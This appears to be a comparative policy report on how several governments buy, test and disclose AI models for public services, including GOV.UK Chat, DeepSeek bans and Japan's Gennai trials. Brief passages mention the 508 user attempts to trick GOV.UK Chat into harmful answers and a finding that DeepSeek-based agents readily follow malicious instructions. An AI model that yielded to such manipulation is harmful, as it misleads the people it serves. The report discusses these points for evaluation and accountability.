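The wording of a waiver determines whether it lets an official take part in a purchase. The Lever quotes Sacks's March 2025 cryptocurrency waiver, which covers "particular matters of general applicability" in that industry. Such a waiver lets an official work on a rule for all companies but not on a contract with one of them. If his AI waiver has the same limit, Sacks could help write the order on biased AI, which affects every developer that sells to the government, but could not help an agency choose between Gemini and Claude. There is no public evidence that he took part in an agency's choice of model.

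Outsiders have trouble checking such waivers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators objected that Sacks's financial disclosure was not public, so nobody could verify the facts behind the cryptocurrency waiver. The Lever notes that Trump had fired the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics a month before granting the waiver.

In September 2025, Democratic lawmakers asked whether Sacks had worked more than his allotted 130 days, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). By June 2026 he was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that he praised a change to that month's executive order on frontier models that cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. The change helps developers release models sooner. Sacks had long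 favoured lighter regulation, so his support for the change isn't evidence that he acted to benefit his investments.

### Do political donations buy contracts?

Musk spent at least $250 million supporting Trump in the 2024 election, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. Leaders of other AI companies have also given large sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC later that year. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and a critic of Trump, gave millions to support Kamala Harris in 2024.

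Anthropic itself gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The contractor ban may or may not apply to a gift like that, depending on whether the company contracts directly with the government and whether the money is for elections.

The early civilian deals don't closely follow these donations. In 2025 GSA offered agencies products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for about a dollar or less, and Microsoft, which had Hoffman on its board, got its own agreement. Anthropic lost its federal business for a time in 2026 after a public dispute over contract terms. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei suggested that the administration disliked the company partly because it hadn't donated to Trump. He later apologised for the memo's tone. His suspicion is understandable, but he wasn't a neutral observer, and the court ruling in Anthropic's favour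 relied on officials' reaction to the company's public criticism, not on donations.

Donations could still influence less visible decisions, such as which company gets a meeting or which model appears on a government website. That influence would be very hard for an outsider to prove, because a donor's product may also be good or cheap.

Moynihan, in *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity*, worries more about what happens when control of the government changes. He argues that people who want politically neutral civil servants should also want neutral contractors, and he doubts that a future Democratic president could treat Musk as neutral.

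But agencies can't reject vendors because their leaders support the other party. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that a city could not punish a contractor for its political support, and Anthropic won in California partly because officials had retaliated against its speech. A Democratic administration that removed Grok because of Musk's donations would risk losing in court on the same grounds. It could lawfully remove Grok for failing a test that it applied to every model, and its case would be stronger if it had published the test beforehand.

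### Who can challenge a choice?

A losing bidder usually has the best chance of stopping a purchase. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) upheld 14% of the protests it decided on their merits in the 2025 fiscal year, most often because an agency had judged technical quality or price unreasonably. The figure understates the effect of protests because agencies often correct a problem before GAO rules.

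Only a company with a direct economic interest can protest, though, and the $1 AI deals showed how narrow that rule is. Ask Sage, an AI platform company, challenged the deals, arguing that the prices broke commercial pricing rules and would lock agencies in. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, also complained that agencies had "no clear understanding" of the price after the first year, as Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reports.

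GAO dismissed the protests against OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. In GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the decision on ChatGPT, the reasoning has two steps:

1. GSA had added ChatGPT Enterprise to Carahsoft's Schedule contract in June 2024, more than a year before it publicly announced the listing. The $1 offer only changed the price list. GAO treats a change to an existing contract as contract administration, which it normally doesn't review.
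2. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the new work should then have been open to competition. But Ask Sage also sold through Carahsoft, so it was a supplier and not a potential bidder for the contract. It therefore had no right to use the exception.

GAO ruled the same way on Claude, which GSA had added in July 2025. Ask Sage had argued that it competed with OpenAI and Anthropic through the same reseller. GAO accepted that the offers might hurt Ask Sage's sales, but ruled that this was not the kind of interest that allows a protest.

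Ask Sage had also protested the Gemini offer, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025), but there appears to be no published ruling on that protest. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that after the dismissals, Chaillan accused the government of using "exploitative loopholes" to avoid competition.

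Under these rulings, vendors can still protest some discounted purchases. If the Household Benefits Administration asked several Schedule vendors for quotes and ignored its own criteria, a losing vendor could protest even if the winner had offered a discount. But an agency can place a $1 order without asking for other quotes, so there may be no losing bidder. Since GAO also wouldn't review the price change, a rival may never get a chance to argue that its model was better.

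A rival could also protest at the Court of Federal Claims, which similarly limits protests to actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest. HHS's planned sole-source award for Claude is easier to challenge than the $1 offers, because a company able to supply a similar chatbot could argue that HHS should have let it compete. No such protest had become public by early December 2026.

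Inspectors general can investigate a purchase even if no losing bidder protests. They can demand an agency's records and interview its staff, so they are well placed to find out why GSA's view of Grok changed, and they can refer possible crimes to prosecutors. They can't cancel a contract, and the president can remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025. GAO can also audit an agency's purchases outside the protest system, usually at Congress's request, but its recommendations aren't binding.

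Congress can withhold money, change the law and compel testimony. But most of the challenges over Grok came from Democrats, who were in the minority and couldn't issue subpoenas on their own. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, for example, demanded information about GSA's testing of Grok, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government*. Senators had a little more leverage at a confirmation hearing, where Edward Forst, Trump's nominee to run GSA, said he had not been involved in the Grok deal but was open to examining how it came about.

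Federal district courts can hear constitutional claims from a vendor the government has punished, as Anthropic's case shows. A person who gets bad advice from a benefits chatbot has no comparable way to challenge the choice of model, because she isn't a bidder and would struggle to show that a different model would have given her the right answer.

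## What rules do Britain, the EU, Canada and Australia set?

An American who gets bad advice from a government chatbot can rarely find out why the agency chose its model. Britain and Canada publish more about individual systems than the US does, and the EU plans to. None of the three sets a minimum accuracy score for models that answer the public, and neither does Australia. They differ on whether a chatbot that only explains rules, like the Household Benefits Administration's, needs a formal assessment.

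### Britain's buying routes and written rules

British public bodies buy under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. They award a contract to the "most advantageous tender" under criteria they publish in advance, which must be clear, measurable and specific. The Act also lets buyers design their own competitions. Officials suggest having shortlisted companies spend two to six weeks building prototypes. They estimate that the whole purchase would take six to ten weeks, compared with at least 24 for a competition based on written bids. In 2025 two ministries planned such a contest for a tool to speed up planning decisions, with a two-week build and a "demo day".

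A department that only wants access to a leading model usually gets it through a cloud company. Official guidance notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not on Britain's frameworks, which are lists of pre-approved suppliers much like GSA's Schedule, and tells departments to get their models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google's cloud business. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial intelligence solutions* lists G-Cloud 14, an online catalogue of cloud services, among the frameworks for buying AI. Departments can sometimes order from G-Cloud without a further competition, so an earlier choice of cloud company may determine which models they can use.

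British agencies have plenty of advice on the criteria for buying AI. The Office for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) covers every stage from planning to managing the contract. Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* also covers hidden costs, ownership of new software and how much risk the buyer will accept. The AI Playbook, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) published in February 2025, has ten principles, such as using the right tool for the job and involving commercial staff from the start. But these documents leave each buyer to decide how much accuracy should count against price.

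Shortly before the Act took effect, procurement blogger Sanchez-Graells warned in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that combining it with prototypes and light-touch buying could cause problems. He also criticised the government for not saying how much it would invest in public-sector digital skills. Without the skills to judge prototypes, departments gain little from seeing them.

No general British law requires an accuracy test before a chatbot goes live. Data protection law requires an assessment when a system poses a high risk to people's privacy, and the Playbook advises departments to test their systems and keep meaningful human control.

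Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments and many of their agencies to publish a record of each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The requirement is government policy, not a statutory duty, and departments were slow to follow it. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January, almost a year after the government made them mandatory for departments.

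### How GDS built and tested GOV.UK Chat

One of the later records covers GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using guidance on the government's main website. It originally used OpenAI's technology and now uses Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). The record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology), lists the version as Claude Sonnet 4, running on Amazon Bedrock. A second model, Amazon's Titan, helps the system search the guidance by meaning.

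The system first rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. Claude then classifies each remaining question, and a search finds relevant passages among about 700,000 sections of GOV.UK pages. Claude writes an answer from those passages. A language model checks the answer's tone and quality, and whether it gives advice, before the user sees it.

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK phone app:

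| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each; 15 week-long diaries | 144 people compared answer speeds; researchers observed 12 users |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the Government Digital Service's (GDS) earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the requirements for published government content, and many of the answers marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. GDS credits the improvement to both its data scientists and better models. Because it also changed model developers during this period, the figures don't show whether Claude is more accurate than OpenAI's models.

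The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer and 9% got an inaccurate one. The other 12% got no answer, which is less dangerous than a wrong answer for someone asking about benefits but still means another search or a phone call.

In the app survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from only 45 responses, so their margins of error are about 13 and 14 points. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster answers. GDS accepted the delay because it considered accuracy more important. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety checks.

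Users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped them all. DSIT says that tests by the government's AI Security Institute also found the system resilient, but acknowledges that they don't guarantee every future attempt will fail.

GDS also says GOV.UK Chat is more accurate on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no scores for them. The Open Data Institute tested general chatbots on such questions and found them generally accurate but very inconsistent, with some answers significantly wrong. Accuracy fell when researchers made the chatbots answer more briefly.

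At least one outside group, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), has tried GOV.UK Chat on tax questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat can help people find the right guidance but that its accuracy "may still be limited". LITRG notes that the chatbot is designed to draw only on GOV.UK pages, unlike assistants that use the whole internet.

GDS opened the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and benefits, and the chatbot had performed as well as in the recent pilot (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). GDS still called the chatbot "experimental" in August (Government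 Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). It had planned to start testing ways to bring the chatbot to the website later in the year.

GOV.UK Chat is easier to examine than most of the American chatbots described earlier. The Government Digital Service's *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the chatbot runs on the same model as Anthropic's Claude. But its transparency record was out of date by June 2026, when it still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 people.

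The record also doesn't explain the choice of Claude. Under "alternatives considered", DSIT lists only GOV.UK's search and navigation. Sam Dub, the lead product manager, explained the choice in a reply to a reader's comment on GDS's blog. He wrote that the team had tested several models, including open-source ones, and chosen the one that gave the most accurate answers without being too slow. That is a sensible rule for a public chatbot, but outsiders can't check how GDS applied it because the scores are not public.

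### Did Britain's memoranda lead to contracts without competition?

The British government has signed memoranda of understanding on AI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026). The memoranda set out plans to cooperate. For example, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (UK government, 2025) covers the government's AI plans and preparation for more powerful AI.

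As written, the memoranda give the companies no advantage in procurement. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding, and states that it does not affect future purchases. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* has similar terms. When an MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, referred to the published texts.

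GOV.UK Chat is the clearest case of a company signing a memorandum and then getting work without a visible competition. Anthropic signed its memorandum in February 2025. By October, DSIT's transparency record listed Anthropic as the chatbot's outside partner and gave the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". DSIT doesn't explain this term or mention other bidders. Anthropic's staff advised GDS on how to use its models and gave engineering support. GDS compared models before choosing Claude, but an internal comparison doesn't give rival companies the right to compete for the work or challenge the result.

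The government did hold a competition for its next assistant. In March 2025, DSIT invited developers with their own LLMs to discuss a pilot, and discouraged consultancies and integrators from taking part unless they had a partner (*National AI Tender for frontier AI companies*, 2025). In August, it published the tender itself, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), an open competition on technical criteria for an assistant to help people enter or return to work. The tender's estimated value was £0. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to build an assistant for GOV.UK, with job seekers as the first users.

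Outsiders still can't see who else bid or how DSIT scored the bids. The DSIT procurement page listed no award notice in March 2026. A £0 contract also falls below the threshold for the Act's full rules, much as a $1 order in the United States doesn't require rival quotes. DSIT planned to follow a successful pilot with a paid national contract in 2026/27. Anthropic isn't guaranteed to win it, but would start with a year's experience of the government's systems that its rivals lack.

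The Ministry of Justice deal is harder to classify. In *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*, Kirkwood (2025) argues that OpenAI used its memorandum to promote AI in public services and then put itself at the "top of the procurement queue". The ministry's contract notice (Ministry of Justice, 2025) records £6.75 million over two years for "Foundational AI Tool" licences, ordered from the reseller CDW through a framework. The notice doesn't mention OpenAI, but City AM's *UK justice ministry adopts ChatGPT to cut red tape* links the contract to ChatGPT Enterprise.

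That kind of order can involve a small competition or a direct purchase, and the notice doesn't show which the ministry used. If there was a competition, it might only have compared resellers' prices for ChatGPT. The ministry had already tried ChatGPT in a pilot, so it might have chosen it even without the memorandum.

Jisc, which provides digital services to universities and colleges, openly chose a direct award to OpenAI in 2026. According to D3 Tenders (2026), Jisc argued that the contract's purpose was to evaluate OpenAI's product, so other companies' products wouldn't meet the requirement. This argument is as circular as HHS's case for keeping Claude. If Jisc had defined its need as learning which assistant suited universities, several developers could have competed. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's memorandum influenced the decision.

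There is evidence that the companies with memoranda got work, some of it without open competition, but no public document shows that a memorandum caused a direct award. The government could settle much of the question by publishing the terms of the Anthropic arrangement and the results of GDS's model comparison.

The wider figures are also a poor measure of how often departments choose a model without comparing it to others. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 AI contracts that public bodies signed without competition after Labour took office in July 2024. The campaign group acknowledges that 60% of the contracts in its dataset didn't legally need a tender. The largest contract is for civil service training that includes AI, and the dataset leaves out orders under long-term frameworks.

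A small purchase made without competition can make it easier to compare models. DSIT's *API Access OpenRouter* (2025) records a £104,000 contract for a platform that gives access to models from many developers.

Britain has also had to manage a personal tie to a vendor. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's 2025 AI plan, was chair of the government research agency ARIA when his new role at Anthropic became public on 2 September 2026. He resigned as chair four days later. The minister responsible, McDonald, told Parliament's science committee in a letter that officials had agreed safeguards in August and that ARIA would make no partnerships with Anthropic while Clifford stayed on until 6 November (McDonald, 2026). The letter concerns ARIA and contains no suggestion that Clifford influenced the choice of Claude for GOV.UK Chat.

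Responsibility for these policies is also changing hands, as the new government disbanded DSIT in July. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes pressure on ministers to clarify their AI strategy.

### The EU: strict award rules, delayed AI duties

The EU has no shared catalogue of AI models for its members' public services. National and local authorities run their own competitions or use their country's frameworks, under laws based on a 2014 directive. The directive applies to most purchases of goods and services worth at least €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for local authorities.

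Authorities in the EU choose the "most economically advantageous tender", which they can judge on price alone or, more usefully for AI, on price and quality together. Their quality criteria must relate to what they are buying, and they must be able to verify bidders' claims. They normally publish the weight of each criterion. A benefits office could therefore give accuracy 40% of the marks and test it, or leave accuracy out of the scoring.

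The directive allows a purchase without competition when, for technical reasons, only one company can supply what the authority needs. There must be no reasonable alternative, and the authority must not have caused the lack of competition by artificially narrowing its requirements. An EU health ministry that defined its need as continuing to use Claude would probably struggle to meet the second condition.

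A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI, building on earlier clauses from Amsterdam. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and audits. They are voluntary, and buyers have to add their own terms on matters such as payment and liability.

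The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The company or agency that provides such a system must test it and show that its accuracy is appropriate, though the Act sets no minimum percentage. The public body using it must monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use and register the system in an EU database, most of which will be public.

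If the Household Benefits Administration were in the EU and built a chatbot on Claude to assess claims, it could have the duties of both a provider and a user of the system. A chatbot that only explained the rules would probably not be high-risk, and the agency's main duty under the Act would be to tell people they were talking to AI.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in July. They will apply to benefits decisions and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. An agency choosing a model today can therefore use it on claims for a year before the duties apply.

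The rules for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, are already in force. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, try to reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. The rules give an integrator better information about a model.

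The Commission also wants to replace the 2014 procurement rules. Its aims include simpler procedures, less reliance on the lowest price and more room to favour European suppliers in strategic sectors. If buyers gave quality more weight, a more accurate model would have a better chance against a cheaper one. The existing directive still governs purchases.

Auditors have found weak competition and incomplete registers. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that the share of public procurement procedures with only one bidder had risen from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. Those figures cover public buying in general, so they don't show how often AI developers face a rival. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, including experiments, and found only 5% of them in the national algorithm register. Government bodies had not assessed the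 risks of more than half of the 433 systems.

### Canada: four levels of impact

Canadian departments can buy AI from a list of pre-qualified suppliers that the government set up in 2019. To join, companies had to show that they had relevant skills and could deal with ethical issues. The list has three bands, for contracts worth up to 1 million, 4 million and 9 million Canadian dollars. It qualifies companies, not models, so each department still writes its own criteria for a purchase. Departments can also get models through their existing cloud and software contracts.

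The main rule on testing is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has been in force since 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before a department uses such a system, staff complete a questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions about its purpose, data, possible harms and safeguards. The result places the system at one of four levels:

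| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Strong safeguards can lower the level. If a department gets at least 80% of the available points for reducing risks, it deducts 15% from its score. For example, a tool for deciding heating support that scores 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. This encourages departments to add safeguards, but also to answer the questionnaire in their own favor.

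Departments must test their data for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. From Level II upwards, they also need an outside or expert review. They must publish the completed impact assessment and keep the right to examine and test proprietary software, so a department may have to reject a model if its developer refuses to allow such tests.

The directive probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only provides information. Experts evaluated the AI Answers service during its trials, so it has had more testing than the directive appears to require.

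The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, shows why this gap matters. In 2025, Canada's auditor general asked Charlie six tax questions. It answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to estimate an accuracy rate, but the comparison would have given the agency good reason to run a bigger test.

Compliance with the directive is also hard to measure. In 2024, Canadian researchers counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government, while its public database held only 18 impact assessments. Many of the tools didn't need an assessment, because they were older than the rules or played no part in decisions. Canada made such comparisons easier in November 2025 by publishing a register of more than 400 AI systems.

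### Australia: chatbots can count

Australian agencies buy AI models through software licences, cloud contracts and panels of approved suppliers. The Commonwealth Procurement Rules require them to seek value for money, which includes quality and suitability as well as price, but set no scoring scheme for AI. The Digital Transformation Agency offers optional template contract clauses, which cover, for example, when a supplier may use AI, what records it must keep and how it must protect government data.

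Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI, a shared platform similar to USAi where public servants can learn about AI and try out tools. The government also announced GovAI Chat, an assistant for staff, in November 2025. GovAI is for employees, so an agency that wants a public chatbot still has to justify and test its own service.

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government first applied in September 2024. A stronger second version took effect on 15 December 2025 and is being phased in, with several deadlines in mid-December 2026. Agencies must keep an internal register of certain uses. For each of these uses, they must name an accountable person and assess the impact. The defence department and intelligence agencies are exempt.

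In Australia, an AI use can require an impact assessment because the public interacts with it directly, even if it makes no decision. The Household Benefits Administration's chatbot would therefore probably need an assessment there, though it might not need one under the American, Canadian and EU rules. The agency considers reliability, fairness and safety in the assessment, but there is no pass mark.

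Agencies must also publish a statement about how they use AI. The statement describes their general approach, and the registers of individual uses are internal, so a claimant may still not learn which model produced the answer she received.

The best audit evidence predates Australia's current policy. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found that the tax office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of the AI models it was using. The tax office had set this requirement itself, which suggests that someone will need to check that agencies finish the new impact assessments.

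### Five sets of rules compared

| Government | How agencies get a model | Written criteria | Testing before public use | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Cloud frameworks, resellers, competitions and some direct awards | Each buyer's published criteria; AI Playbook as advice | Accuracy tests advised; privacy assessment if the risk is high | Records of public-facing and influential tools; contract notices |
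| EU | National competitions and frameworks | Criteria tied to the contract, normally with weights; voluntary AI clauses | Testing and a rights assessment for high-risk uses, mostly from December 2027 | Contract awards; high-risk uses once the duties begin |
| Canada | Pre-qualified suppliers; cloud and software contracts | Each buyer's criteria; right to test decision systems | Impact assessment and bias tests for automated decisions; expert review from Level II | Impact assessments; register of AI systems |
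| Australia | Supplier panels, licences and cloud contracts; GovAI for staff | Value for money; optional AI clauses | Impact assessment for qualifying uses, including many public chatbots | General statements by each agency; contract notices |
| United States | GSA's Schedule, OneGov discounts and USAi; agencies' own contracts | OMB's buying rules and Unbiased AI Principles; agencies set the weights | Seven minimum practices for high-impact uses | Annual inventory of AI uses; summaries of waivers |

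## When does a model's nationality decide the choice?

A model's nationality affects the choice when a government excludes models from certain countries, prefers domestic suppliers, or pays for a national model. US rules include partial forms of the first two. OMB has a loosely defined preference for American AI, and GSA's clause includes terms on foreign control. The German MÖVE paper observes that nationality can also matter without any rule.

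When governments explain their choice of model, they often confuse where a model comes from with where it runs. If the Household Benefits Administration sent claimants' questions to DeepSeek's app, a Chinese company would receive them. But the agency could run the same model on its own computers, using the weights DeepSeek publishes, and the company would receive nothing.

| Stated reason | Policy it supports | Does the model's origin matter? | Does hosting matter? |
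|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government could obtain the data | Exclusion | Not if the developer can't reach the system | Yes |
| Foreign law binds the company | Exclusion, preference | Only if the developer still runs or supports the model | Yes, including the cloud company's nationality |
| A foreign government could cut off access | Preference, national model | Mainly for new versions | Yes, because a downloaded copy keeps working |
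| Training left hidden weaknesses or slant | Exclusion | Yes | No |
| The model should suit the local language and culture | Preference, national model | Only indirectly, through its training | No |
| The country wants its own AI industry | Preference, national model | Yes | Only if it also wants its own cloud industry |

Keeping data in a local data centre doesn't fully protect it from foreign law. US law can require an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Tokyo or Frankfurt.

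### What the DeepSeek bans cover

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first government bans followed within weeks. The main reason was concern about access to data. Fortune (2025) explains the fear that the Chinese government could override a company's privacy protections and obtain sensitive information from officials' devices.

The bans on DeepSeek have different legal bases. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced the first ban by a US state on 31 January 2025, covering government-issued devices, according to Government Technology. Bureaus of the US Commerce Department emailed staff an instruction not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", which Reuters quotes in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. In February 2025, two members of Congress introduced a bill to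 ban DeepSeek from federal devices. Nover, in *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*, compares the bill to the 2022 law against TikTok.

Australia's federal government acted against DeepSeek through a mandatory direction under its protective security policy. The South Australian Government's own ruling required agencies from 5 February 2025 to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" and block access to them. Agencies can seek exemptions only for national security or regulatory work. Taiwan and Italy had also acted by then, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*, although Italy's best-known measure came from its privacy regulator and concerned the public's data.

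Most of this wording is about apps and websites, so it is unclear whether it covers weights that an agency runs itself. The Commerce email probably doesn't cover a copy on a government server that never contacts DeepSeek. South Australia's ruling might, because a downloaded model could count as a "product". The US defense authorization act for 2026 is clearer because it requires the Defense Department to remove AI that DeepSeek developed, which seems to include the weights wherever they run.

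A ban on weights is also hard to enforce. Capital Brief points out that anyone can download, modify and repurpose DeepSeek's models, which makes a total ban much harder than it was for TikTok. An official can block an app by name, but may not recognise a modified copy inside a contractor's chatbot. Microsoft and Amazon were offering DeepSeek's R1 on their own clouds by the end of January 2025.

Concern about where users' data goes is a good reason to ban the DeepSeek app but a poor one to ban a copy of the model on a closed government server. CAISI's finding that agents built on a DeepSeek model were far more likely to follow malicious instructions is a better reason, because that weakness stays with the model wherever it runs. But an agency could give every model the same test and reject those that fail, without needing a rule against Chinese models.

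### How Japan chose its domestic models

Japan prefers domestic models without excluding foreign ones. Its Digital Agency runs Gennai, an AI platform for government employees. About 100,000 people had access by the end of May 2026, and the agency plans to extend it to 180,000. The agency's *ガバメントAI源内の展開状況* (2026), a status report, lists four models in Gennai's chat tool at that time: three versions of Claude and Amazon's Nova Lite.

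On 2 December 2025 the agency invited Japanese companies and research institutes to offer models for a trial. It argued that government work needs models that suit Japanese vocabulary and respect Japanese culture and values. It also wanted to reduce dependence on foreign AI and give domestic developers steady demand. Of these reasons, only the fit with Japanese vocabulary, culture and values concerns how well the model does the job, and a foreign developer could in principle provide it.

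The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The model must run on the government's cloud and be secure enough for moderately confidential information.
- The developer must supply benchmark results that compare it with leading foreign models, including on invented facts, bias and harmful content.
- It must be useful for government work, and the developer must help agencies adapt their applications to it.
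- The developer must provide it free until the end of March 2027 and let the agency publish some of the results.

Applicants also had to explain how they collected their training data, how they kept out pirated material, and what they would charge from April 2027. They had to state whether they had built the model from scratch or on another developer's model, but the conditions did not rule out building on another developer's. CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies* lists a version of Meta's Llama, adapted by the Japanese firm ELYZA, among the seven models selected in March 2026. A "domestic" model could therefore be an American model that a Japanese company had adapted.

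Each applicant then took a 50-question test online. Officials revealed the questions on the spot and watched the model answer, so companies couldn't prepare for them. One sample question asked about a nonexistent 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" to see whether the model would invent its contents. Others covered administrative law, ambiguous Japanese grammar and discriminatory requests. The agency also tested whether models could accurately explain Japanese history and the government's official positions. That is reasonable for a tool that helps draft replies to parliament, as long as the model isn't required to endorse the positions it explains.

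The agency published the subjects and sample questions but no weights or pass mark. It also gave each company different, randomly chosen questions, which helped keep the test secret but made the scores harder to compare. If a model answers 80% of 50 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test could screen out poor models but couldn't reliably rank good ones.

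By May 2026 the agency had contracts with five companies: NTT Data for tsuzumi 2, SoftBank for Sarashina3 mini, NEC for cotomi v3, Fujitsu for Takane 32B, and Preferred Networks for PLaMo 2.0 Prime. None of the contracts covered the Llama-based model. This shorter list still has a foreign connection, because Fujitsu developed the Takane family, launched in 2024, with the Canadian company Cohere.

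### A blind trial with no published result

The next stage compares three of the five Japanese models (tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime) with the foreign models already in Gennai. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a blind test, planned for September to November 2026, in which employees pick the answer they prefer without knowing which model produced it. The Japanese models run on SAKURA Cloud, the only domestically developed service in the government's cloud programme, so the trial covers both where the models come from and where they are hosted.

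Hiding the models' names is a good way to stop national loyalty from affecting employees' judgments. But eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) objects that employees may still prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. It adds that the agency had not published the sample size, the mix of tasks, or how it would measure errors and cost. If the Japanese models are slow in the test, readers will also need to know whether the model or the cloud caused the delay.

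The agency plans to publish a summary this winter, but no results had appeared by early December. The only published figures cover Gennai as a whole. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) describes a user survey in which 31.2% of respondents rarely or never used the platform. Satisfaction with Gennai isn't evidence for the domestic models, because most of its chat has run on Claude and Nova.

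Japan's local governments show more clearly that where a model comes from and where it is hosted are separate choices. Polimill, a Japanese company, announced that it would offer GPT-5.4 from Microsoft data centres in Japan to about 800 municipalities, according to AI News' *Polimill's Generative AI "QommonsAI" for Public Sector Adopts Azure OpenAI* (2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also chose Polimill to lead a trial of the Japanese model PLaMo in five municipalities. In October, the city of Ibaraki began testing another Japanese model, tsuzumi 2, for paperwork in some of its schools, running it locally instead of using an outside AI service (Umebayashi (2026), in *小中学校の校務に“自前運用”の国産LLM NTT西と茨木市が全国初の実証*).

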